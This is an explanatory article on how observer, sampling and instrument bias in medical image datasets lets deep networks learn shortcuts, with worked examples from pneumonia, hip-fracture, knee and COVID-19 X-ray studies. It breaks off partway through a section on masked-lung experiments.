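# Observer, sampling and instrument bias in clinical image datasets and their effect on deep learning

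## How a clinical image dataset is made and where bias enters

A clinical image dataset is a collection of medical images (X-rays, tissue slides, photographs of the skin or the retina), each labeled with a diagnosis or finding by a person or a procedure. Researchers use these datasets to train deep neural networks, computer models with millions of adjustable numbers, to predict the label from the image. The aim is to detect the same disease in new patients.

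Hospitals take clinical images with particular machines, from the patients who happen to come to them, and particular people position, mark and label those images. Where any of this differs between diseased and healthy cases, a network can predict the label from that difference without learning what the disease looks like. Such a fault is called bias. Pot, Kieusseyan and Prainsack (2021), in *Not all biases are bad*, quote a definition of bias from medical research as a feature of a study's design, execution or analysis "that makes evidence misleading".

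Three kinds of bias matter most for image datasets. *Sampling bias* is a systematic difference between the patients or images in a dataset and those the model is intended for, or between the ways the dataset's makers gathered its classes, such as diseased and healthy. *Instrument bias* is a systematic difference in images caused by the device, its settings or its processing rather than by the patient's body. *Observer bias* is a systematic effect of what people do to an image or how they label it. All three work through attributes, meaning any recorded or recordable property of an image other than the disease, such as the hospital, the scanner, a ruler in the picture or the person who graded it. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identifies 29 sources of bias between data collection and the use of a finished model.

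### From the decision to scan to the training set

A woman who has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, at a hospital in Hanoi may have come for routine screening, or a doctor may have sent her because of a lump. Cancer is much more likely in the second case. Women who cannot reach a clinic have no image at all. Sampling bias can therefore start before anyone takes an image. A later test can also introduce it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe skin lesions that doctors first examine through a dermoscope, a lighted magnifier. Only the suspicious ones go on to biopsy, so a dataset that accepts only biopsy results as labels lacks the lesions that did not look suspicious. Researchers' exclusion rules add to the bias. Drukker and colleagues point out that staff use portable X-ray machines for patients who are likely to be sicker. A team that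 leaves out portable images therefore also leaves out much of the severe disease.

Instrument bias enters when the machine takes the picture. *VinDr-Mammo*, a public set of 20,000 mammograms from two Hanoi hospitals, contains images from three manufacturers' equipment. Mammography machines can produce one version of an image for further processing and another for the radiologist to read. The hospitals had stored only the radiologist's version, so every image in the set carries some manufacturer's processing. Differences between machines do little harm while each machine is used on the same mix of patients, but they do a great deal when one machine is in the ward where the sick patients are. The first form of observer bias, the effect on the image, also enters at this stage, when people position the patient, put letters on the film to show left and right, or lay a ruler beside a mole (a habit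 whose effect researchers have since studied in real images).

The hospital archives each image in DICOM format, which joins the pixels to a header with details of the patient, the machine and its settings. Before release, a team selects and cleans the images. The *VinDr-Mammo* team drew 5,000 examinations at random from 2018 to 2020, which protects against hand-picking, but the patients still came from two hospitals in one city. A script then removed identifying details from the headers, and the team blacked out a rectangle in each corner of the image, where a name might appear. Other teams convert the files to ordinary picture formats or drop scans with visible faults, which *Deep learning workflow in radiology* describes as normal curation. These steps are harmless if every image goes through the same ones, but if the diseased cases come from one export and the healthy cases from another,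 the files will differ in ways unrelated to the disease.

The label is added last. It rests on a reference standard, the procedure whose result the makers take as the truth, such as a biopsy or a panel of experts. Labelling often has several stages. In the pipeline of *A Real-world Dataset and Benchmark For Foundation Model Adaptation*, the initial labels come from medical trainees, blood tests or an existing model, and senior specialists take part in a second stage. To save work, teams also divide the images among several readers, who label separately without agreeing on a shared standard. *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell, 2023) describes this practice as common.

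The second form of observer bias, its effect on the label, can enter at each of these points. Some of this bias is social. Pot and colleagues cite a study of breast screening in which radiologists were less likely to detect cancers in women from ethnic minorities or with low incomes, and labels taken from such readings would contain the same errors. Bias can also come from the labelling software. Drukker and colleagues imagine a program that shows an expert two patches of lung and asks which is more likely to be diseased. The patch on the right is always the one that an earlier program scored higher, and the expert soon notices and starts to favour that side.

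### Training, testing and the AUC

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the label is "diseased". During training, a program compares this number with the label and computes a loss, which is large when the network gave that label a low probability. The program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process over the whole training set many times. Castro and colleagues explain that developers also set aside a validation set to monitor progress and a test set that they should use only at the end. All scans of one patient must be in the same set, because otherwise the network can score better by recognising the patient. This is a form of data leakage, which Koçak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*.

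The usual score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only ranking, so doubling every predicted probability would not change it, as long as none had to be capped at 1.

An *internal test* uses held-out images from the same sources as the training data, while an *external test* uses images from sources not used in training. Any accidental difference between diseased and healthy cases in the training set also appears in the internal test set, so a high internal AUC is not evidence that the network learned to detect the disease. An external test can expose this problem if the new source does not share the same accidental difference.

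### Noise, imbalance and the statistician's bias

A tired reader who mislabels one image in twenty at random adds noise. These errors have no consistent direction, so a larger dataset largely averages them out. If a reader tends to call faint shadows pneumonia, that is a bias, and adding more images labelled by the same reader does not reduce it. Noise and bias are not always easy to tell apart. The grain in an X-ray varies randomly from pixel to pixel, but if one scanner's images are always grainier than another's, the amount of grain identifies the scanner.

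Class imbalance means that one class has many more images than the other. A dataset with nine benign lesions for every malignant one is imbalanced, but it has no sampling bias if the prevalence (the share of patients with the disease) is the same in the clinic that will use the model. A dataset that is half malignant would have a sampling bias with respect to that clinic. Imbalance still causes problems. A model that calls every lesion benign would be right nine times out of ten, and Koçak and colleagues warn that training for overall accuracy can badly hurt performance on the rarer class.

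In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the difference between its average over many repeated samples and the true value. Machine-learning researchers use this sense when they contrast bias with variance, which is how much predictions change depending on which training images were drawn. Expected squared error is the sum of squared bias, variance and noise that no model can remove. This statistical bias is different from dataset bias. A large network has little statistical bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but that also means it will fit the pattern in a faulty dataset. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *No Fair Lunch* with a hypothetical perfect model that would make no errors on its biased training set but would still reflect the bias.

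### Selection on a common effect

Sampling bias can also create a correlation between two unrelated factors when each raises the chance that a patient enters the dataset. This is called Berkson's bias, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who demonstrated it for hospital patients in 1946.

Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have pneumonia and 100 have an enlarged heart, and that the two conditions are unrelated, so 10 people have both. The hospital X-rays everyone with either condition, and 81 of the 810 people with neither. Of the 100 X-rayed patients with an enlarged heart, 10 (10%) have pneumonia. Of the other 171, 90 (53%) do. An enlarged heart is therefore strong evidence against pneumonia in the hospital's archive, even though the two are unrelated in the town, and a network trained on the archive would learn this association.

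*Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar invented example with gout and rheumatoid arthritis. The two diseases are unrelated across 10,000 patient charts, with a risk ratio of 1.0. Among the 1,427 patients who attended the rheumatology clinic, the ratio is 0.11, as though gout protected against rheumatoid arthritis. Selecting on a consequence of the clinic visit, such as a joint-fluid test performed mostly by rheumatologists, produces the same distortion. Admitting only biopsy-proven cases to an image dataset can also produce it, as can including only people in hospital, people who took a test or volunteers, the three routes into COVID-19 studies that *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* examines.

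Selecting patients by diagnosis alone causes a milder bias. A researcher who includes every patient with cancer and one in ten healthy patients changes the prevalence of cancer in the dataset, but not how often a given feature occurs within each class.

### Why a good learner uses an artefact

Training lowers the average loss and has no other goal. With the usual loss, the lowest possible average belongs to the network whose output equals the actual share of diseased cases among images that look like the one in front of it. Everything visible counts towards that share, including a ruler. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If an artefact is independent of the anatomy within each class, then

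odds of disease given the image = prior odds × [P(anatomy | diseased) / P(anatomy | healthy)] × [P(artefact | diseased) / P(artefact | healthy)]

where the prior odds are the share of diseased images divided by the share of healthy ones. The artefact simply multiplies the odds by its own ratio. (If staff prefer to put rulers beside large lesions, ruler and anatomy overlap and the factors no longer separate so cleanly.)

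In an invented set of 1,000 skin lesion images, 10% of the lesions are malignant, and a ruler appears in 40% of the malignant images and 10% of the benign ones. Of the 130 images with a ruler, 40 (about 31%) show malignant lesions, compared with 60 of the 870 without one (about 7%). A model that used only the ruler would reach an AUC of 0.65. A network that ignored the ruler would therefore have a higher loss on this dataset than one that used it.

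Suppose a new clinic puts a ruler in every image. The ruler carries no information there, but the network still multiplies the odds of malignancy by four. A lesion whose anatomy supports a probability of 10% gets 31%, and one whose anatomy supports 50% gets 80%. If doctors remove every lesion above 30%, they will remove many harmless moles. The AUC in that clinic would only partly reveal the problem. Since the factor is the same for every image, their ranking doesn't change, and the AUC drops only to the level the anatomy supports.

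This happens even to an ideal learner, and real networks may do worse. A *shortcut* is an attribute that a model uses to predict the label although it is not a sign of the disease, and *shortcut learning* is training that produces such a model. According to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), networks tend to learn shortcuts that lower the error over other features because the shortcuts are simple. A network that relies on the ruler may have learned less about lesions. Shortcuts can also be invisible to people, such as the traces of JPEG compression in ordinary photographs that the same paper studies. In medicine, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as typical sources.

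Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, examined KAU-BCMD, a public set of mammograms from Saudi Arabia. They gave a simple classifier only the width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio of each image file, without any pixels. It separated breasts that radiologists had rated suspicious from those rated normal with an AUC of 1.0 in one copy of the dataset and 0.979 on average in another. No image size occurred in both classes. Resizing every image to the same dimensions did not solve the problem, since four crude measures of sharpness and contrast still reached an AUC of 0.847. Any network could score well on such data, and other teams could replicate the score, without anyone learning anything about breast cancer.

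An attribute can become a shortcut only if it is associated with the label and a network can detect it in the image. A ruler that appears in a quarter of the malignant images and a quarter of the benign ones fails the first condition, because the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the ruler's presence doesn't change the odds of malignancy. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) calls these two properties utility and detectability, and measures both. It found a similar case in a large set of skin photographs, where networks could partly read skin colour from the image, but skin colour was almost useless for predicting malignancy.

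The second condition can fail too. In one part of a Chinese mammography set, Toufah and colleagues could predict malignancy from the serial number in the patient's identifier with an AUC of 0.99, whereas image size gave 0.50 and the texture measures 0.58. A network that receives only pixels cannot use the serial number, but it could use something that changed along with it, perhaps a machine setting, if that affects the pixels in a way those crude measures miss.

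Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report an experiment on this second condition. They first trained networks to tell patient groups apart in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. Then they relabelled a random quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained disease classifiers on the altered labels, and tested them on correct ones. Where the AUC for telling the groups apart was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group tended to fall more the easier the group was to recognise. This fits the theory, since a network that cannot tell the groups apart has to treat them alike, and the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. However, every combination above 0.9 was a chest X-ray and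 every one below it a photograph of skin or retina, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of how recognisable a group is from the effect of image type.

### The causal account of dataset bias

Bayes' rule explains why a network uses the ruler, but not why rulers and cancer went together. The reason they did determines whether the association will hold elsewhere. Castro and colleagues propose describing datasets with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They begin with the arrow between image and label. When the label is a biopsy result, editing the photograph would not change it, so the disease is the cause and the image the effect. But a radiologist's outline of a tumour would change if someone edited the scan, so there the image causes the label, and a model trained on such outlines learns to reproduce one team's way of drawing them. Training data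 can differ from later patients' data in five respects: the population, the prevalence, how the disease shows in the body, the annotation and the image acquisition.

Jones and colleagues apply the same tools to groups within a dataset. They divide the content of an image into features that the disease causes and features that reveal an attribute. A dataset is free of bias, on their definition, when

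P(label | disease features, attribute features) = P(label | disease features)

so that somebody who already knows the disease features gains nothing from the attribute. Their attributes are mostly patient groups, but they include the traces of equipment where different hospitals use different machines. An attribute can break the equation through the prevalence of the disease, its presentation or its annotation. For each route they give one hypothetical example in which a model should use the attribute and one in which it should not.

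| Difference between groups | A model should use it | A model should not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: the disease is more common in one group | Alzheimer's disease in brain scans of older patients | Skin cancer rates that differ by race because access to clinics differs |
| Presentation: the same disease looks different | Breast cancer in men and women, whose tissue density differs | Regions that send patients to ultrasound at different stages of disease |
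| Annotation: similar patients get different labels | Osteoporosis, where doctors take age into account in the diagnosis | Labels that software extracts more accurately from reports in one language than in another |

Sampling bias can produce the first two differences, and observer bias in labelling is an example of the third. The scheme has no separate row for instrument bias, which I think is its most useful lesson.

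Sampling bias can produce the first two differences, and observer bias in labelling is a case of the third. Instrument bias has no row of its own. It can produce a difference in presentation, because different equipment can make the same disease look different. More often, the traces a scanner leaves in an image let the network identify which group the image belongs to, and this is useful for prediction when the groups differ in any of the three ways. For this reason, Jones and colleagues expect a network in the ultrasound example to pick up the scanner artefacts of each region.

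The two examples in each row can look identical in the data. Jones and colleagues argue that no analysis of images and labels alone could tell them apart, because opposing causal diagrams can fit the same observations equally well. A diagram is therefore an assumption about how a dataset came about, and real datasets may combine several of these routes. Castro and colleagues' first recommendation is to reconstruct the dataset's history, including who was included, which machines were used, and who labelled the images by what rules.

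## Pneumonia and hip fractures: images that reveal the hospital

In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues presented CheXNet, a network they said could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays at the level of radiologists. All their images came from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the network and tested it on patients from other hospitals. They knew of no earlier study that had done this for deep learning in radiology.

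The pooled dataset contained 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the 42,396 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of the 112,120 from NIH and 1.0% of the 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Differences between the patients explain part of this gap. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Differences in labeling probably explain another part. The software that extracted Mount Sinai's labels from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility, which was a looser rule than the other two sites used. The pooled dataset therefore had both a sampling bias and an observer bias.

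Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held back a fifth of the patients at each hospital for internal tests, and used the Indiana images only for external tests.

| Training images | Internal AUC | External test | External AUC | P value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | <0.001 |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | 0.580 |
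| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | <0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | 0.273 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | 0.001 |

The external AUC was lower in all five comparisons, but the drop was statistically significant in only three. Neither network trained at a single hospital did significantly worse in Indiana. This is weak evidence that they transferred well, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network in Indiana was 0.644 to 0.807, too wide to rule out a considerable loss.

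The last row is odd because the jointly trained network had a higher AUC on the two test sets together than on either one alone. Its AUC was 0.931 on the combined images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on NIH's, about the same as the networks trained at each hospital separately.

### What the hospital alone predicts

A model could, without using the image, give every Mount Sinai patient the same high score and every NIH patient the same low one. Its AUC on the pooled data can be calculated from the published counts.

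1. Mount Sinai has 14,515 images with pneumonia and 42,396 − 14,515 = 27,881 without. NIH has 1,353 with and 112,120 − 1,353 = 110,767 without. Together that makes 15,868 with pneumonia and 138,648 without.
2. A random image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai with probability 14,515 / 15,868 = 0.915. A random image without pneumonia comes from NIH with probability 110,767 / 138,648 = 0.799.
3. The model ranks a pair correctly when the pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other image from NIH. This happens with probability 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731.
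4. If both images come from the same hospital, the scores tie. This has probability (0.915 × 0.201) + (0.085 × 0.799) = 0.252. A tie counts as half a success, which adds 0.126.
5. The AUC is 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857.

Zech and colleagues added such a model to their study after outside reviewers had read the analysis, and measured an AUC of 0.861 on the test set. The small difference comes from the mix of test patients. (The accuracy figures imply that about 36% of the Mount Sinai test images had pneumonia, slightly more than in the full set.)

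The calculation also explains the pooled AUC of 0.931. Almost three quarters of the pairs used to compute it compare a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia to an NIH image without it, and knowing which hospital each image came from is enough to rank those pairs correctly. Given its modest AUC within each hospital, the jointly trained network must have ranked at least 97% of them correctly to reach 0.931. Doctors don't face that comparison, because the patients they see are all from the same hospital.

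The effect is even clearer at a fixed sensitivity. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the jointly trained network detected about 95% of the pneumonia cases. The network then correctly classified 70.6% of patients without pneumonia as negative on the pooled images, but only 45.1% on Mount Sinai's images alone, 23.4% on NIH's and 23.0% on Indiana's.

Most of the drop in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore comes from an internal score that was too high, rather than from the jointly trained network being worse at detecting pneumonia in the Indiana images. Its AUC at Indiana was higher than that of either single-hospital network, though with 39 cases that may be luck.

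### Reading the hospital from the image

All this assumes that a network can distinguish the hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were individually enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in acquisition, image processing or compression could explain this.

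Using data from a single hospital does not avoid the problem. A network sorted 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department without error. The researchers found an obvious reason only when they looked through the images themselves. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines whose images were archived with black and white reversed. The prevalence of pneumonia also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

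In other datasets, the gap in disease rates between image sources can be much wider. PadChest is a public set of chest X-rays from one hospital in Alicante, Spain, taken with equipment from two manufacturers. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) used a training split in which about half the images came from each manufacturer's equipment, but 219 of the 248 images of a collapsed lung came from one manufacturer's.

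### Cohorts that differed only in where the pneumonia was

A network that can recognise the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia. The comparisons above can't show whether it does, because Indiana differs from the other two hospitals in its patients, wards, machines and labelling rules, and any of these differences could lower an AUC.

Zech and colleagues therefore built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, with equal rates in men and women, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. In the table below, the column for the hospital alone applies the earlier calculation from counts to each cohort's design. Zech and colleagues measured the other AUCs.

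| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal, the internal and external AUCs were almost the same (P = 0.88). The internal AUC rose as prevalence became more unequal, and it was significantly higher than the Indiana AUC in all four unequal cohorts.

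This experiment supports a causal reading far better than the natural comparisons, because the researchers set the prevalence gap themselves and kept the hospitals, labelling rules, number of patients and type of network the same. The internal AUC also rose whichever hospital had the higher prevalence. If Mount Sinai's pneumonias had simply been easier to see, moving the cases to NIH should have lowered the AUC.

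However, moving the cases from one hospital to the other also changes the kind of pneumonia in the training data. In the first cohort, 99% of the cases come from Mount Sinai, where patients are older and labels looser, so the network may have learned a narrower picture of the disease, which could contribute to the low scores in Indiana. Those scores are also imprecise, with intervals of 0.552 to 0.730 for the first cohort and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. The experiment is strong evidence that unequal prevalence inflates internal test scores, but weaker evidence that it makes a network perform worse at other hospitals.

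### Hip fractures and the scanner

Members of the same group then looked for shortcuts inside one health system. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture according to the radiologist's report. Each image came with five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, department, technician, day of the week and whether the doctor had ordered the image as a priority.

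The images predicted all of these better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for telling apart the two most common scanners, 0.98 for the manufacturer, 0.79 for a priority order and 0.78 for the fracture itself. The hospital-process data known when the image was taken predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 alone, and adding the image did not improve the prediction. Doctors decide where to send a patient and how urgently to order the X-ray based on how likely they think a fracture is, so these data already contain much of the diagnosis.

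To find out what the image model was using, Badgeley and colleagues tested the same model on different test sets. They paired each of the 207 test images that showed a fracture with one that didn't. The AUC was 0.77 when they chose the fracture-free images at random and 0.76 when they matched patients by age and sex. Matching on all five patient traits lowered it to 0.67. Matching on the hospital-process data as well lowered it to 0.52 (interval 0.46 to 0.58), about what random guessing would give.

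The preprint of the study, which has the same title, gives the counts behind this (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018). At the same threshold, the model flagged 153 of the 207 fractures both before and after full matching, because the fracture images were the same in both test sets. But it wrongly flagged 26% of the fracture-free images in the ordinary test set and 63% of those in the matched set, which came from patients the hospital had treated like fracture patients.

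This result may not apply to every fracture detector, because a network that detects fractures well has less to gain from information about the scanner. The researchers built a weak model so that they could compare many models quickly. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced the output to ten numbers and fitted a simple classifier to those. Only 572 of the training images showed a fracture. They also repeated the matching on an Australian model by William Gale and colleagues, which first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. That model's AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, though the researchers had fewer variables to match on.

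### When the hospital is legitimate information

A doctor who knows that a patient is in intensive care will rightly think pneumonia more likely than in an outpatient. One can argue that a network that recognises the ward from the image is doing the same thing, and that calling this bias is a mistake. Bayes' rule seems to support this argument, since the prior odds belong in the calculation.

The argument holds for a system that works alone in the hospitals that supplied its training images, as long as the prevalence in each stays roughly the same. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a model acting autonomously can benefit from patient and process variables, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone knows it uses them.

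This shortcut fails when the model is used at another hospital. A network trained at Mount Sinai, where a third of patients had pneumonia, still bases its predictions on that rate elsewhere. When Zech and colleagues plotted observed against predicted risk, where a slope of 1 is ideal, the Mount Sinai network had a slope of 0.047 at NIH, and the NIH network had a slope of 10.4 at Mount Sinai. The shortcut could also fail within Mount Sinai if the emergency department got the same machines as the wards, because the old link between equipment and risk would break without any change in the patients.

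The difference in prevalence must also reflect a difference in disease. Part of the gap between Mount Sinai and NIH probably comes from the looser labelling rule. A network that raises its pneumonia estimate because of that part has learned how one hospital's software labels reports, which is not evidence about the patient's lungs.

Even valid prior information causes errors when the model advises a radiologist who already has it and counts it twice. Suppose two wards of equal size have pneumonia in 10% and 40% of patients, an average of 25%, and an image from the second ward shows nothing informative. A network that recognises the ward correctly returns 40%, which is twice the average odds (2/3 against 1/3). The radiologist assumes that this estimate came from the lungs, treats it as evidence that doubles the odds, and applies it to the 40% already expected for that ward. The odds become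 4/3, or a probability of 57%, although the true figure is 40%.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting. They combined the fracture model's output with the patient traits as if the two were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84. A model that took the image and traits together, and so could learn how they overlap, reached 0.86. The loss was small but statistically significant, and the first approach still beat the traits alone, which scored 0.79. AUC may understate the harm, since it doesn't measure whether a stated risk of 57% is accurate.

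The better way to use the hospital as prior information is to enter it as a separate input. The doctor can then see how much of the estimate comes from the image and how much from the setting, and a new hospital can enter its own prevalence. Neither is possible when a network infers the hospital from the pixels. In either case, knowing the hospital cannot help rank two patients on the same ward with images from the same machine, which is often what doctors need to do.

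### Cross-hospital tests since 2024

According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues trained models in 2024 on over 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research collection. The models could predict whether a person drank beer or ate refried beans, which nobody expects an X-ray to show. Dartmouth Health, where the team works, says the cues the models used included differences in equipment and markers of the clinical site. Removing such cues helped only marginally, because the models learned other patterns. They could also learn the year an X-ray was taken.

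Some of the same researchers had shown how the clinic could affect such predictions. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a network identified with over 95% accuracy which clinic had taken a knee X-ray, and the clinics differed in their patients and outcomes. The network that predicted diet may have used more than the clinic, though. Badgeley and colleagues could predict sex, age and body mass index from hip X-rays, and knee X-rays may reveal them too. All three are plausibly associated with what people eat and drink. Because the network could have used any of this information, its accuracy in predicting beer drinking is not evidence that beer visibly changes the knee.

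Different hospitals usually have different machines. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of changing hospital from the effect of changing machine. A network was trained to recognise COVID-19 on 300 chest X-rays from one Fujifilm model at a hospital in Santander, Spain. On images from the same Fujifilm model at a second hospital, the AUC was 0.098 lower. On a Carestream machine at that second hospital, which processes images differently, it fell by a further 0.091. On a General Electric machine, whose detector also converts X-ray exposure into brightness by a different rule, it fell by another 0.146, to the level of chance.

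Half the images in every set showed COVID-19, so the network could not have used the hospital or the machine as a shortcut to the label. A change of instrument can therefore make a network fail even when it has no such shortcut. The sizes of these effects are rough estimates because each test set had 94 images and there was one machine of each type.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, ran the largest set of tests. They trained seven kinds of network on each of four public datasets, tested every trained network on all four, and averaged the results over six labels, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and no finding. The table gives the AUCs for DenseNet-161, which had the best internal score on three of the four datasets.

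| Trained on | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) | ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | PadChest (Alicante) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| CheXpert | 0.561 | 0.848 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.652 | 0.516 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.578 | 0.646 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Many of the external results are no better than guessing. Another DenseNet-161 identified the source dataset with a sensitivity of at least 0.999 for three datasets and 0.897 for CheXpert, so hospitals are as easy to identify in these newer collections as they were in 2018. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the choice of network.

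Their results only partly fit that conclusion. When trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, DenseNet-161 scored 0.490, but ResNet101, another standard network, scored 0.860 on the same images with the same labels. They trained each network only once per dataset, so it is unclear how much of this gap would remain if they trained the networks again.

A newer study casts more doubt on the near-chance figures. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also trained on the NIH images and tested on images from Stanford. Their average AUC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, whereas Rafferty and Rajan's networks scored between 0.484 and 0.538. On images from two Hanoi hospitals, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 over ten findings. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels may explain the rise, since panels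 of radiologists labelled the external images, while software extracted the NIH labels from reports.

Labels alone cannot explain why the two studies disagree about Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan's networks reached up to 0.848 there when trained on Stanford's images and scored against the same imperfect labels. The studies also differed in the findings they covered, the X-ray views they included and how they trained their networks. Some of these choices must matter a great deal, so the near-chance results are a poor guide to how much performance generally drops when a network is used at a different hospital.

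The drop in performance was even smaller in Thailand. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that a chest X-ray system had a mean AUC of 0.994 on its internal test and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 other hospitals. The hospitals were all in the same country, but their equipment and patients varied.

In both studies, models that ranked images well still missed many cases at new hospitals. The Thai system kept the threshold from its home institution and detected only 67% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung has lost its air, at the other hospitals, despite an AUC of 0.983 for that finding. The drop was larger at Stanford, where Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network detected fewer than 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42% at NIH with the same threshold. Its AUC for that finding at Stanford was still above 0.82.

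## COVID-19 X-rays: diseased and healthy images from different sources

Mount Sinai and NIH each had patients with and without pneumonia, so a network could only partly predict the label by recognising the hospital. In many of the COVID-19 datasets that researchers assembled in 2020, however, the diseased and comparison images came from entirely different sources, so recognising the source could be enough to predict the label.

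Early in the pandemic, the standard swab test for the virus's genetic material (RT-PCR) was scarce and could take days. X-ray machines were available almost everywhere, so many teams tried to train networks to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Few large collections from a single hospital included patients both with and without the disease, so teams combined images they found online. The COVID-19 images often came from a public repository started by Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues, which gathered cases from doctors and websites. Most of the comparison images came from collections older than the pandemic. One popular collection contained X-rays of children aged one to five from Guangzhou, China.

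*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes an early example. Narin and colleagues took 50 COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository and 50 healthy ones from the children's set, and reported 98% accuracy. Small children have smaller rib cages than adults, so a network could have reached that score by distinguishing children from adults.

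Sampling bias is most extreme when all the COVID-19 images come from one source, A, and all the healthy images from another, B. Recognising that an image came from Mount Sinai multiplied the odds of pneumonia by about 4.5, whereas recognising source A determines the label. A network that detects the disease perfectly and one that only recognises the source would give identical answers on every image of an internal test. Adding more images from the same two sources would not distinguish the two networks, and neither would reweighting, because source A has no healthy images to give more weight to.

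### X-rays with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni tested how easily a network could identify an X-ray's source without relying on signs of disease. They used the 144 frontal X-rays then in Cohen's COVID-19 repository, the NIH images, Stanford's CheXpert collection and the children's set. They scaled each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side and covered the centre with a black square, which hid most of the lungs. Then they trained AlexNet, an early image network, to identify the source. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing Cohen's repository from each of the other sets.

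| Black square | NIH | CheXpert | Children's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels wide | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 270 pixels wide | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| 240 pixels wide, with contrast evened out and top and bottom edges cropped | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.974 |

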